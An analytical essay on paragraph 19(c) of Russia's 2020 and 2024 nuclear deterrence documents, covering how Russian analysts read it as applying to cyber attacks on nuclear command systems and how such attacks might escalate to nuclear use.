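# Russian nuclear doctrine and Russian analysts on cyber attacks against nuclear command systems

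## What do Russia's 2020 and 2024 documents say about attacks on its nuclear command?

Russia's published nuclear doctrine is a short document called the Basic Principles of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence. President Vladimir Putin released the first public version in June 2020 and replaced it in November 2024. Both versions list conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Most are what one would expect from a nuclear power, such as a nuclear attack or a conventional war that threatens the country itself. A more unusual condition, in paragraph 19(c), is an adversary's action against state or military sites whose loss would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. Neither version mentions cyber attacks, but many Russian analysts read this condition as covering them, which would make an intrusion into a computer network possible grounds for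 nuclear use.

Many of those sites belong to Russia's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. NC3 consists of the people, command posts, sensors and communications links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order.

### How Russia's nuclear command works

The Russian arms-control researcher Ryabikhin (2019) describes the main parts of Russia's nuclear command system in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. A national command centre, opened in December 2014, has a separate section for the strategic nuclear forces. The land-based missiles have their own central command post, in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow, with constant links to almost 6,000 officers on duty. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal called Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase", which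 is part of the automated command network Kazbek. Permission to fire takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two of the three terminals.

The early-warning system feeds this chain. Its satellites detect missile launches, and its ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. According to Ryabikhin, the satellites give Russia only about a minute of extra warning. For a time Russia largely lacked that minute. At the end of 2014 it had three old satellites, one of them faulty and the other two operating for a few hours a day. Russia has since launched replacements and built a new generation of radars.

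*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001), edited by the arms researcher Pavel Podvig, describes how a warning becomes a launch order. When a satellite detects launches, duty officers at the General Staff's central command post judge whether the signal is credible. The top leadership's terminals switch on, and the president can then issue a "preliminary command", which connects all the links of the system so that it is ready to carry a launch order. Once radars have confirmed the attack, the president decides whether to fire and at what scale, and the order goes out with its authorisation codes to missile launchers, submarines and bombers. The chapter draws on a few open publications from the 1990s, so the details may well be out of date.

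All of this has to happen fast because Russia keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. In a surprise attack, the leadership would have a few minutes. In 1995, a research rocket from Norway set off the system, and the alert reached all three Chegets, including President Boris Yeltsin's. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* recounts that the crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline.

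Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian foreign ministry official, judges in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (2020) that the Russian arsenal is not survivable enough for Russia to absorb an attack and answer with whatever is left. If he is right, the sensors and command posts matter almost as much as the missiles. A ten-minute outage, a nuisance in most military networks, could make Russia miss its chance to launch on warning. Russia has backups, including reserve command posts and Perimetr, a Soviet-built system for ordering retaliation if the leadership is dead or out of contact. Even so, the 2001 chapter treats an early attack on command and communications as a threat to any Russian response, partly because the Soviet Union had concentrated the decision heavily at the top.

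### A planning document, not a war plan

Putin approved the Basic Principles by decree on 2 June 2020. In Russian law the text is a strategic planning document, a type that ministries also produce for civilian fields. Stefanovich (2020), in *Russia's Basic Principles and the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, stresses that officials use it as a basis for procurement planning, legislation and other bureaucratic work, not as a war-fighting manual. The Carnegie Endowment's *Decoding Russia's Official Nuclear Deterrence Paper* (2020) compares it to the Nuclear Posture Review, in which US administrations set out their nuclear policy.

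In 2020 Russia published its Basic Principles for the first time. The government had approved an earlier version in 2010 but kept it secret, as one Russian expert notes in Bogdanov, Topychkanov and colleagues, a set of comments that the Russian International Affairs Council gathered that year. The operational plans are presumably still secret. Johnson, in *Russia's Deceptive Nuclear Policy*, has no doubt that separate guidance for using the weapons exists, and cannot believe that Moscow would release it. The Basic Principles are therefore better evidence of what Russia wants others to think would bring nuclear use closer than of what its General Staff has planned.

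On 19 November 2024, Putin signed a second decree that annulled the first and put a revised text into force that day. The President of Russia's *Politique d'État de la Fédération de Russie* (2024) gives that decree in French. The Russian title stayed the same, but the official English translation of *osnovy* changed from "Basic Principles" in 2020 to "Fundamentals" in 2024. Some independent translators prefer "Foundations".

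### One Russian sentence, several English ones

A comparison of only the official English versions suggests that Russia widened paragraph 19(c) in 2024. *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020) quotes the 2020 wording, which refers to an "attack" on critical "sites". The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) refers instead to "actions" affecting "elements" of critical "infrastructure". The newer wording seems to set a much lower bar, and it sounds much more like a description of hacking.

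The Russian sentence, however, is the same in both years, word for word. The 2020 original is in the President of Russia's *Об Основах государственной политики Российской Федерации в области ядерного сдерживания* (2020), the decree of that June. The 2024 original appears alongside an independent translation in the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a publication of the US Naval War College. For 2020 there is also an independent translation by a US research organisation, CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020). Broken into its parts, the sentence comes out like this:

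| Version | What the adversary does | To what | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian original, 2020 and 2024 | *vozdeystviye* (action upon, effect on) | critically important state or military *obyekty* (objects, facilities) | will lead to the *sryv* (breakdown, disruption) of the nuclear forces' response |
| Official English of 2020, as in Bugos | "attack" | "critical governmental or military sites" | "would undermine nuclear forces response actions" |
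| CNA, 2020 | "actions affecting" | "critically important state or military objects" | "could lead to the disruption of retaliatory actions" |
| Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024 | "actions" "affecting" | "elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" | "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces" |
| Russia Maritime Studies Institute, 2024 | "a strike" | "vital governmental or military sites" | "would undermine its nuclear forces' response actions" |

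The English translations differ in both years, but in opposite directions. In 2020 the official version used the narrow word and CNA the broad one, while in 2024 the ministry used broad wording and the Naval War College translators wrote "a strike". The broad reading is closer to the Russian. *Vozdeystviye* can mean any kind of effect on a thing, with or without force, and Rainer Böhme's German translation, in dgksp-diskussionspapiere's *Russlands Nukleardoktrin* (2024), uses the equally broad "Einwirkung". In using "elements" and "infrastructure", however, the ministry moved away from the original, which refers only to facilities. The ministry may have wanted foreign readers to notice the looser English, or it may just have had a different translator, but either way the change is in the translation, not the policy.

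The end of the sentence, which describes the attack's result, gets less attention than it should. In Russian, the loss of the facility *will* lead to the *sryv* of the response. *Sryv* often means complete failure, and Böhme translates it as "Vereitelung" (thwarting), whereas the English "undermine" suggests only weakening. Under the Russian wording, nearly any kind of adversary action might qualify, but only if it puts out of service something the nuclear forces need to respond.

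Neither version identifies the facilities. Stefanovich says they are commonly understood to be military and civilian government command posts, the system for directing the nuclear forces in battle, the infrastructure of those forces, and early warning.

### The other conditions, and what changed in 2024

Paragraph 19 of the 2020 Basic Principles listed four conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Condition (a) was reliable information that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies, which amounts to a public statement of launch on warning. Condition (b) was the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies. Condition (d) was conventional aggression against Russia "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy".

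Putin previewed the revision on 25 September 2024, after a yearlong analysis by a group drawn from several ministries (Liang and Mutalov 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*). The decree followed within days of reports that President Joe Biden would let Ukraine fire US long-range missiles deeper into Russia (Kimball 2024, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). The biggest change is to condition (d), which a conventional attack now meets if it creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty "and (or) territorial integrity". Belarus has the same protection as Russia. Kacprzyk (2024) writes in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* that the previous threshold had stood since 2010, and he considers the new one lower.

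Condition (e) is new. It applies when Russia receives reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles and these cross its border. Sokov had asked in 2020 why the list included launches of ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles, since a mass launch of cruise missiles would have counted in Soviet times. The new condition fills that gap. Condition (b) now also covers Russian forces and facilities abroad.

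Despite the other changes, 19(c) stayed the same. In Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues, a second set of comments from the Russian International Affairs Council, six Russian experts discussed the differences between the two texts, and none mentioned 19(c). It still covers only facilities of the Russian Federation, while (a), (b) and (d) also cover allies or Belarus. Unlike (d), it has no test of scale, so an action that did little physical damage and threatened no territory could meet its terms if it crippled the nuclear response.

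Neither document includes cyber weapons in its list of military dangers, so the lists do not directly show whether such an action could be a cyber attack. The 2020 list has six entries, including missile defence, hypersonic weapons, attack drones and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The 2024 list has ten, and its additions include anti-satellite weapons, large exercises near the border and the blocking of transport links. Both documents mention "information" measures, but only among the means that Russia itself uses to deter others.

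### Possible use, not automatic use

Paragraph 19 doesn't support Sokov's description of it as a list of cases in which Russia would "(almost) definitely" use nuclear weapons. The ministry's English text lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of use, and the Russian also refers to possibility. Both versions leave the decision to the president. Both also list an adversary's uncertainty about the scale, time and place of any nuclear use as a principle of deterrence, so some of the vagueness is deliberate. Before using nuclear weapons, the president may tell other states that Russia is ready to do so, which could serve as a threat.

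The launch procedure may also constrain a nuclear response to such an attack. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, nobody can send a launch order until the command system has a "missile attack" signal, which normally comes from early warning. If an adversary disabled a command post while no missiles were in the air, the president and the defence minister would have to order the General Staff's command post to generate the signal manually. This arrangement prevents a president from starting a nuclear war alone. If it is still in place, a nuclear response under 19(c) would be a deliberate act by at least two people, and technically a first strike rather than launch on warning.

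### The idea before 2020

The link between attacks on nuclear command and the use of nuclear weapons is much older than the published text. The same 2001 chapter says that, under Russian military doctrine, Moscow could consider a first strike after an attack on key elements of the early-warning system or of command and communications, which is very close to 19(c). But its endnote offers weaker evidence, quoting the 1993 doctrine, in which Russia dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The quoted passage warns that deliberate threats to the nuclear forces, to early warning, or to nuclear and chemical plants could make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear, but it doesn't set a rule for when to strike first.

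Russia's 2000 military doctrine, which Arms Control Today printed in English as *Russia's Military Doctrine*, listed the disruption of strategic nuclear forces and early warning among the main external threats to Russia. It separately listed hostile "information-technical" operations, a threat close to cyber attack that the 2020 text left out. Its passage on nuclear use mentioned neither threat and covered only weapons of mass destruction and large-scale conventional aggression. The 2014 Military Doctrine's clause on nuclear use also omitted attacks on command or early warning, covering only weapons of mass destruction and conventional aggression that threatened the existence of the state.

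Bugos and Stefanovich both found no equivalent of 19(c) in the earlier doctrines, although Bugos adds that Russian officials had hinted at it. On this point their case is stronger than that of Sokov, who thought the 2020 text contained little that was new. The US had already included attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems among "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, and one of the experts in Bogdanov and colleagues considers the Russian text partly an answer to that review.

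Writing in July 2019, Ryabikhin mentions a proposal for the military doctrine to say that Russia would treat an attack on its early-warning system as evidence of a coming nuclear strike. The drafters left it out, and Ryabikhin was glad. In June 2020, Putin signed the decree that contained paragraph 19(c).

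## Does the condition cover cyber attacks?

The condition probably covers cyber attacks, but only a narrow class of them. Paragraph 19(c) depends on an attack's effect on Russia's nuclear response and does not specify the means, so it would probably include hacking that had that effect.

The Russian wording supports reading 19(c) to cover cyber attacks. Russia's 2017 law on the security of critical information infrastructure defines a computer attack as a deliberate *vozdeystviye*, by software or hardware, on that infrastructure's *obyekty*, and 19(c) uses both nouns. There is also evidence against this reading, since Russian drafters named information threats in the 2000 military doctrine but left them out of the later lists of military dangers. But nobody reads 19(c) as excluding missiles, bombs or saboteurs, which it doesn't mention either.

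Even if 19(c) covers cyber attacks, it would not cover one that emptied Russia's banks but left the nuclear forces able to respond. Air & Space Forces Magazine, a US trade publication, reported that the decree allowed nuclear retaliation for "massive cyber action" if the intent was to disable Russian command and control, but the text mentions neither the size of an attack nor the intent behind it.

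The clause can be read in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal for hacking. The natural reading is that the adversary's action must actually put the facility out of service. Read strictly, though, the words about disabling only describe which facilities count, those whose loss would disrupt the nuclear response, so any hostile action against such a facility would be enough, even if it did no damage. Stefanovich seems to favor the first reading, since he takes the clause to mean any interference that would undermine Russia's ability to retaliate.

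### What Russian analysts make of it

Stefanovich wrote six weeks after the 2020 decree that there was "wide consensus" among Russian experts that 19(c) includes cyber threats. He cites no survey, but the sites he lists as critical, from command posts to early warning, all depend on computers and communications links, so it is easy to read 19(c) as covering cyber attacks. Dmitri Trenin, then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, was more tentative in a Carnegie Endowment commentary three days after the decree, writing that the new provision "may refer, for example, to cyberattacks" that could disable strategic command and control.

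The Russian International Affairs Council's 2020 panel (Bogdanov and colleagues) provides a rough check on the consensus. Only two of the eight experts, who included Stefanovich, mentioned cyber attacks. None argued that 19(c) excludes them, so this is not evidence of disagreement, but cyber attacks were evidently not what most of the experts noticed first.

Vitaly Kabernik, of MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, was one of the two. He thinks the clause only looks new and in essence legitimises a response to sabotage, "including operations in cyberspace". He is more interested in why Russia felt the need to write it down, and takes this, together with other passages in the document, as a sign that Moscow has become less confident that its nuclear forces could survive and keep working under attack.

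The other was Natalia Romashkina, who heads the information-security department at IMEMO, the Moscow research institute where Stefanovich also works. She reads 19(c) as addressing the possibility of a cyber attack on critical infrastructure, including nuclear facilities. She proposes that Russia set out concrete actions it would take after such an attack, which could lay the foundation for deterring the use of information weapons. She notes that Russian planning documents contained no specific conditions or responses for this case.

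Three years later, in her part of *Information Technologies and International Security* (Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich, 2023), she sounded more cautious. She writes that the role of nuclear weapons in preventing information attacks looks "purely theoretical" so far, though she expects the issue to become more acute. Her idea also had little support in Moscow. According to *Living in Digital Denial*, many Russian officials and experts deride cyber deterrence of any kind as unworkable.

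Two other panellists wrote about conventional weapons. Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant at the PIR Center, a Russian arms-control think tank, took the document to mean that conventional aggression against nuclear forces could bring a nuclear response. Alexander Yermakov, an expert with the Council, read 19(c) as referring to conventional attacks on NC3, and thought the development of non-nuclear hypersonic weapons had made it necessary to spell this out. Neither view conflicts with the cyber reading, because a clause written with missiles in mind can still cover hacking. But if the drafters were thinking of missiles, they may never have worked out how the clause would apply to a computer network.

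Alexey Stepanov, of the Institute of US and Canadian Studies in Moscow, was the most critical. He called 19(c) an important addition but "worded as vaguely as possible". He could not tell what kind of attack it meant, how Russia would establish who was responsible, or whether "nuclear forces" meant all nuclear forces or only strategic ones. The 2024 Basic Principles repeated the sentence without clarifying any of these points.

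### What officials have said

Official comment from 2020 doesn't settle whether the condition covers cyber attacks. In August of that year, two General Staff officers, Major General Andrei Sterlin and Colonel Alexander Khryapin, explained the new policy in the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear* (2020), an Associated Press report in Air Force Times, summarises their article. The passages it quotes are about missiles and "red lines", chiefly the warning that Russia will treat any incoming ballistic missile as nuclear because the warhead can't be identified in flight. The report doesn't mention cyber attacks, and it describes 19(c) as a response to "what could be a conventional strike".

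In December 2020, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told foreign military attachés that military confrontation was spreading to cyberspace and outer space, and that this raised the risk of incidents caused by interference with the systems that control nuclear weapons. He added that in these conditions nuclear deterrence remained a key element of Russia's military security. Romashkina and colleagues omit some text between the warning and the statement about deterrence, so Gerasimov may not have linked the two as closely as the quotation suggests. Still, he was worried about the kind of event that 19(c) seems to describe, though in the quoted remarks he neither cited the clause nor threatened a nuclear response to hacking.

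### Spying software in a command network

Suppose Russian technicians find foreign software that has only copied messages in a network that carries nuclear orders. The intruder has acted on a critical facility but hasn't disabled anything. 19(c) doesn't apply on the stricter reading, though it might on the looser one.

The technicians also can't be sure that spying was the whole purpose. Stefanovich points out that near-identical tools can collect information from a system or attack it. In his chapter in the 2023 book, he compares such a tool to a nuclear missile, in which the delivery vehicle is separate from the payload. An intruder who got in with a relatively harmless payload can try to swap it for a destructive one if tensions rise. After finding the tool, Russia would have to guess what payload would come next.

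Western analysts also worry that a state could mistake cyber espionage for an attack. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, lists this among the main dangers. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), which came out of a dialogue between non-governmental US and Russian experts, describes officials who discover an attempt to collect data and take it for a "time bomb". Nothing in 19(c) indicates whether the condition would be met if Russia itself put the facility out of service by shutting the network down to clean it.

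### A power grid that also feeds a command post

Here the intruder attacks a civilian electricity network, perhaps without knowing that it powers a nuclear command post. That ignorance would not matter, since 19(c) has no test of intent. Whether the condition applies depends on whether the grid is a "critically important state or military" facility and whether its loss would disrupt the nuclear response.

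Stefanovich reads the condition as covering civilian infrastructure, but the civilian sites he lists are government command posts, not utilities. The Foreign Ministry's looser English translation, which refers to "elements" of "infrastructure", would fit a power grid better than the Russian text does. The requirement that an attack disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces is harder to meet. If a command post switched to its own generators and kept working, the attack would not meet this requirement even if it blacked out a whole region. If the generators failed too, the same attack might qualify, and the attacker could not know this in advance. For this reason, NTI recommends that both countries reduce the links between nuclear systems and civilian infrastructure. It notes that they have agreed not to attack critical civilian infrastructure, but that the war in Ukraine has put that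 commitment in doubt.

### A satellite link with two users

Many military systems serve conventional and nuclear forces at once. An adversary in a conventional war would have good reason to interfere with a satellite link that Russian ground troops use, and might not know that nuclear orders travel over it as well. Such interference easily counts as *vozdeystviye*, whether it comes through malicious code or radio jamming. (Stefanovich considers the line between cyber and electronic warfare blurry in any case.)

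Whether 19(c) applies again depends on its wording about the nuclear response. If orders could still get through by another route, the response would survive and 19(c) would not apply. It is less clear whether 19(c) covers a link that fails for twenty minutes and then recovers. Such a link has not been put out of service in the ordinary sense, but Russia could have missed its chance to launch on warning. Stepanov's question about which nuclear forces the clause protects also matters here. If they include short-range weapons, many more shared links could trigger 19(c). Russia has not published a list of these links.

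### An intrusion by an unidentified group

Paragraph 19(c) applies to the actions of an "adversary". The Russian Foreign Ministry text of 2024 defines a potential adversary as a state or a coalition of states, and the 2020 version also directed deterrence at states and coalitions. An intrusion by a criminal gang or a lone hacker would therefore apparently not qualify, however much damage it did. An intrusion by a group working for a hostile government presumably would. The 2024 text treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, but it has no such rule for hackers and does not specify how much support would make a government responsible.

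Russia would first have to find out who the intruders were. Romashkina and colleagues list four kinds of possible culprit: states, groups acting for them, private organisations (terrorist or commercial), and individuals. Any of them may operate under a "false flag", leaving traces that point to somebody else. Karasev (2020) adds in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* that an anonymous, cross-border environment makes attribution very difficult. The US research organisation IDA, in its advice on protecting American NC3, recommends planning as though immediate attribution were impossible.

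Conditions (a) and (e) require "reliable" data about a missile launch, which early-warning systems are designed to supply. Condition (c) does not require reliable data, although evidence about a cyber attack would nearly always be worse. In the 2023 book, Alexey Markov divides attribution into a technical part, which traces the source of an attack, and a legal part, which assigns responsibility for it. He rates the legal part's reliability as low. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov and Nikolai Patrushev, as secretary of the Security Council, repeatedly dismissed Western accusations of Russian hacking for lack of evidence. To invoke 19(c) over an intrusion, Moscow would have to make the same kind of accusation, under far more pressure and with far more at stake.

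### Do Western nuclear powers have the same policy?

Romashkina argued in 2020 that US, British and French strategic documents "clearly state" the possibility of a nuclear response to malicious action in the information space. If so, 19(c) would only bring Russian policy into line with theirs. Stefanovich, writing a few weeks later, saw a close parallel to 19(c) in the United States but not in Britain, and the documents mostly support him.

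The closest parallel to 19(c) is American. Under the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US could consider using nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on nuclear command. Like 19(c), the definition lists targets but not means, so its application to cyber attacks is again an inference. The inference is strong because the same review warned of growing threats to American NC3 in cyberspace. The definition was also wider than the Russian clause and covered attacks on civilians and infrastructure, including those of allies and partners. In January 2022, Deep Cuts, a German, American and Russian arms-control project, also described the two countries' language as similar.

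Later that year the Biden administration replaced the 2018 review with its own, which dropped the list and gave nuclear weapons the role of deterring nuclear attack and a narrow range of other high-consequence, strategic-level attacks. Blinding America's early-warning system would presumably fall within that range, but the review does not state this explicitly.

Romashkina is wrong about Britain. Stefanovich found that British officials acknowledged the cyber threat to their nuclear systems, but he found no sign that they counted it among "the most extreme threats" that nuclear weapons deter. His chapter in the 2023 book repeats the point, citing British government guidance from 2022. That book, which has Romashkina as its first author, therefore contradicts her earlier claim. Stefanovich does overlook a provision in Britain's 2021 Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy, which reserved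 the right to reconsider the promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if emerging technologies came to have an impact comparable to weapons of mass destruction. Those technologies might one day include cyber weapons, but the provision is far from a clear statement.

French policy is less clear. France's nuclear weapons protect its "vital interests", a term that Stefanovich notes Paris deliberately leaves undefined. The 2013 French defence White Paper extended that protection to aggression by a state in any form. Like 19(c), this would allow a nuclear response to a cyber attack by not ruling it out. Romashkina also cites NATO's position that a serious cyber attack could trigger Article 5, its collective-defence clause. But Article 5 commits each ally to help by taking the action it deems necessary, and does not mention nuclear weapons.

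## How could a cyber attack on nuclear command lead to nuclear use?

Russian specialists disagree about whether hackers could get into their country's nuclear command system. In a 2017 chapter for Carnegie, Alexei Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov wrote that the systems commanding the strategic forces are isolated and highly protected, and therefore "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks". They worried more about the radio channels that control satellites, especially early-warning satellites. Someone who disabled those channels, or used them to create a false warning, could start an unintended nuclear war. The three gave the subject one paragraph because secrecy kept them from saying anything "even remotely specific".

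Writing in 2020, Karasev accepts that isolation and old, custom-built equipment once protected command systems, but thinks this protection is disappearing. Repairs and upgrades can introduce new flaws, and the Defence Ministry had announced that the missile forces would switch entirely to digital transmission by 2020. Isolation also fails against insiders. The Stuxnet malware got into Iranian nuclear facilities that had no connection to public networks, possibly on a portable drive that an employee planted. Karasev shares the concern about satellites raised in the 2017 paper and adds that an adversary could plant malicious software while engineers are still assembling and testing them.

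Karasev has the better argument about isolation, since Stuxnet shows that isolation alone is not enough to protect a system. But he has hardly any evidence about Russia. His examples are mostly foreign, such as British submarines running a modified Windows XP and an American audit that found critical vulnerabilities in nearly every major weapons programme tested between 2012 and 2017. He admits that secrecy makes the real level of the threat hard to assess.

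How an intrusion might end in nuclear use is a separate problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set out four scenarios in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, and Stefanovich reviewed them in 2019, when the Russian version came out:

1. Warning systems falsely indicate a nuclear attack during a crisis.
2. A cyber attack disrupts communications between officials, weapon operators or foreign counterparts.
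3. An adversary plants a flaw in the weapons themselves, for instance through a supplier, so that they may not work.
4. Someone uses hacking to help steal a weapon or defeat its security devices.

Stefanovich considers all four NTI scenarios realistic, though simplified. Of these, false warnings and broken communications could most directly lead a government to order a nuclear strike. An attack blamed on the wrong country could also do so, though NTI does not include it.

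### A false warning

Suppose that during a crisis an intruder feeds false data into Russia's early-warning system. Duty officers see a warning of approaching missiles, and the president orders launch on warning. Since no missiles had been launched at Russia, Russia would have started the war. This case fits published condition 19(a), on incoming ballistic missiles, not 19(c), because Russia would believe it was responding to a missile attack. It might never learn that there had been a cyber attack.

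Stefanovich objects that an early-warning system has many elements, and that a decision to retaliate is highly unlikely to rest on only one of them. All of them would have to fail or be hacked, and give the same false picture. The best-known false alarm supports this objection. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not establish that the alarm was false but reported it as false anyway. It later became clear that no other source had supported the satellite report. Topychkanov recounts the incident in "Autonomy in Russian nuclear forces", an essay in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

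The objection is weaker in a fast-moving war. According to Topychkanov, operators in real combat would have almost no time for separate checks. The 2017 Carnegie chapter adds that ground radars could not confirm an attack by long-range hypersonic gliders in time, so a decision to launch might have to rest on satellite warning alone. An intruder also might not have to deceive every sensor. Karasev describes attacks that alter or replace data on its way to the operator. If this happened after the system had combined its sources, the extra sensors would not help. Stefanovich himself accepts that a military crisis raises the danger of a hasty decision.

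The danger of a false warning also depends on how much Russia relies on launch on warning, which specialists disagree about. Karasev treats it as Russia's adopted posture. Topychkanov writes that it was the main principle of Soviet planning but lost its central place as the early-warning system decayed after 1991. Podvig (2026) goes further in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, writing that since the early 1970s Soviet forces had planned mainly to ride out an attack and then retaliate. If Podvig is right, Russia could wait for the first explosions before deciding, and a hacked warning would be much less dangerous. But if Sokov is right that too little of the arsenal would survive, Russian decision-makers would see waiting as too risky.

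### Lost contact, or the fear of it

A cyber attack could also cut the links to the missiles. Commanders who lose a network in a crisis can't immediately tell whether it broke down or was attacked, or whether a larger attack is beginning. A leader who expects to lose the rest of the network has a reason to order a launch while the order can still get through.

Fear of such an attack could be enough to lead to nuclear use, even with no malicious code in the command systems. Stefanovich discusses the American idea of "left of launch", which means stopping an enemy's missiles before they take off, by cyber attack or other means. Russia's General Staff calls it "pre-start intercept". Drawing on the British institute Chatham House, he imagines a Party A that fears Party B can do this and therefore uses its weapons early in a conflict. If B is bluffing, A may call the bluff and the deterrent fails.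 If B does trust its cyber weapons, it may become overconfident and bring on the war.

No cyber attack has led to nuclear use in this way, and Russia has taken precautions against it. A country with hardened reserve command posts and several ways of sending a launch order has less reason to launch early. This is why Podvig considers a survivable command system a normal, even essential, part of running a nuclear force rather than a sign of paranoia.

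The pressure would be greatest in a conventional war. The Carnegie chapter is mainly about entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces and threats that lets a conventional war endanger nuclear forces and their command. It describes a Russian concept called "air-space war", in which the West bombards Russia for days or weeks without using nuclear weapons. According to the chapter, such a war would quickly turn nuclear if conventional weapons kept hitting strategic forces and command systems.

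They quote Sergei Sukhanov, the chief designer at a company that builds strategic defences. Sukhanov argued that Russia cannot shield the whole country from such an attack and should therefore force the enemy to stop through an "operation of nuclear deterrence", which they take to mean limited nuclear use. They say this logic is widely accepted in Russia, although they doubt that the United States has either the means or the plans for such a campaign. But if Russian commanders expect this kind of war, they will probably take a network failure during missile strikes as part of it.

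The same paper criticises Russian strategists for assuming that any decision to use nuclear weapons would be rational. They reason that nuclear war is extremely unlikely because nobody would choose it. This overlooks a war that develops as each side reacts to the other's last move, with both convinced that they are only defending themselves.

### Blaming the wrong country

If Russian nuclear command were attacked during a confrontation with Washington, the United States would be the obvious suspect, though it might be innocent. The 2017 paper considers it unlikely that any great power would interfere with nuclear command, because the result could be a nuclear exchange. It considers terrorists or "rogue states in a crisis situation" more likely to do so. Karasev is especially worried about "false flag" attacks. Launch on warning would leave Moscow very little time to find the source of such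 an attack. He concludes that small countries and even non-state groups, which are not bound by any arms-control agreement, now play an indirect part in the nuclear balance between the great powers.

Terrorists seem the least likely culprits, though. Karasev notes that a cyber attack with effects comparable to weapons of mass destruction would need specialists, long preparation and models of the target system. He cites an estimate by the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab that Stuxnet cost $100 million to develop. A criminal gang probably couldn't mount such an attack, but a hostile intelligence service might.

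This path to nuclear use is also slower than one that starts with a false missile warning. If a command post fails and no missiles are flying, Moscow does not face an impact within ten minutes and has time to investigate. It might not use that time if it took the failure as the start of a larger attack. An intrusion blamed on the wrong party would therefore be most dangerous if it coincided with a false warning or a wider loss of communications.

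### What would set off Perimetr?

All three paths so far depend on a decision by Russia's leaders. Perimetr, the backup system for ordering retaliation, raises the question of whether a cyber attack could cause a launch without such a decision. Topychkanov's essay covers this question in the most detail, but it predates Russia's 2020 Basic Principles and is mainly about automation, not hacking.

According to Topychkanov, a person can put Perimetr on alert, or it can go on alert by itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack. It then sends the General Staff a request for a yes-or-no decision. If the president is alive and reachable, the General Staff passes the request to the president and returns the decision. If the General Staff doesn't reply, the request goes to the Cheget, and then to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Perimetr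 starts the retaliation only if none of them replies. Special command missiles then fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining weapons.

Topychkanov finds it difficult to imagine cyber or conventional attacks alone setting off the system, because sensors must first confirm that a nuclear attack has happened. Even after a false alert, authorised commanders could see every change in the system's status and cancel the process at any stage.

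This depends on the sensors being accurate. The same essay describes a Soviet warning system that falsely reported missiles many times. Perimetr's sensors may well be harder to fool. Podvig gives detected explosions on Soviet territory as an example of the confirmation the system needs, and evidence of a nuclear explosion should be harder to forge than a satellite's report of a launch.

The rest of the chain offers less protection because a loss of communications moves it forward. A cyber attack that cut off the General Staff, the Cheget and the missile forces' command centres would have the same effect on Perimetr as the leadership's death. It might also block the cancellation that Topychkanov relies on. Hacking alone still would not meet both conditions for full retaliation but, on Topychkanov's description, hacking combined with a few real nuclear explosions might. This could happen in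 a limited nuclear war if one side hit a few targets in Russia and disrupted communications at the same time, even without any plan to kill the leadership.

According to Podvig, reserve command posts can act on their own only if the leadership has already issued the preliminary command that readies the system, and the posts have lost contact and have confirmation of an attack. If he is right, Perimetr cannot put itself on alert, and an intruder would also have to forge the preliminary command or trick the leadership into issuing it.

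### Too little left to retaliate with

Topychkanov's larger concern is that Perimetr may no longer be able to ensure mass retaliation. When it entered service in 1985, the Soviet Union had 39,197 nuclear warheads. In 2018 Russia had about 6,850, of which 1,420 were operationally deployed. The United States and its allies could combine nuclear, conventional, cyber and electronic attacks in a first strike, and American missile defences might stop some of the Russian missiles that survived. He thinks too few would remain for mass retaliation.

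Relying on retaliation then looks unwise. Topychkanov cites Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, who warned in 2018 that American intermediate-range missiles in Europe would make Perimetr ineffective and force Russia to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strike. According to Topychkanov, such risks had led the Russian authorities to contemplate an offensive posture, with carefully limited nuclear strikes early in a war, though he still described Russia's posture as defensive.

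Cyber attack is one item in this argument's list of threats, with no estimate of how many warheads it would prevent from being launched, so the argument would be almost as strong without it. The argument also fits badly with the chapter that Topychkanov co-wrote two years earlier, which reports calculations that neither country could reduce the damage from retaliation to an acceptable level by striking first. A few dozen surviving warheads would fall far short of Soviet-style mass retaliation but could still destroy a few dozen cities. Even so, Russian leaders who believed the more pessimistic view would be less willing to wait if their command network were failing.

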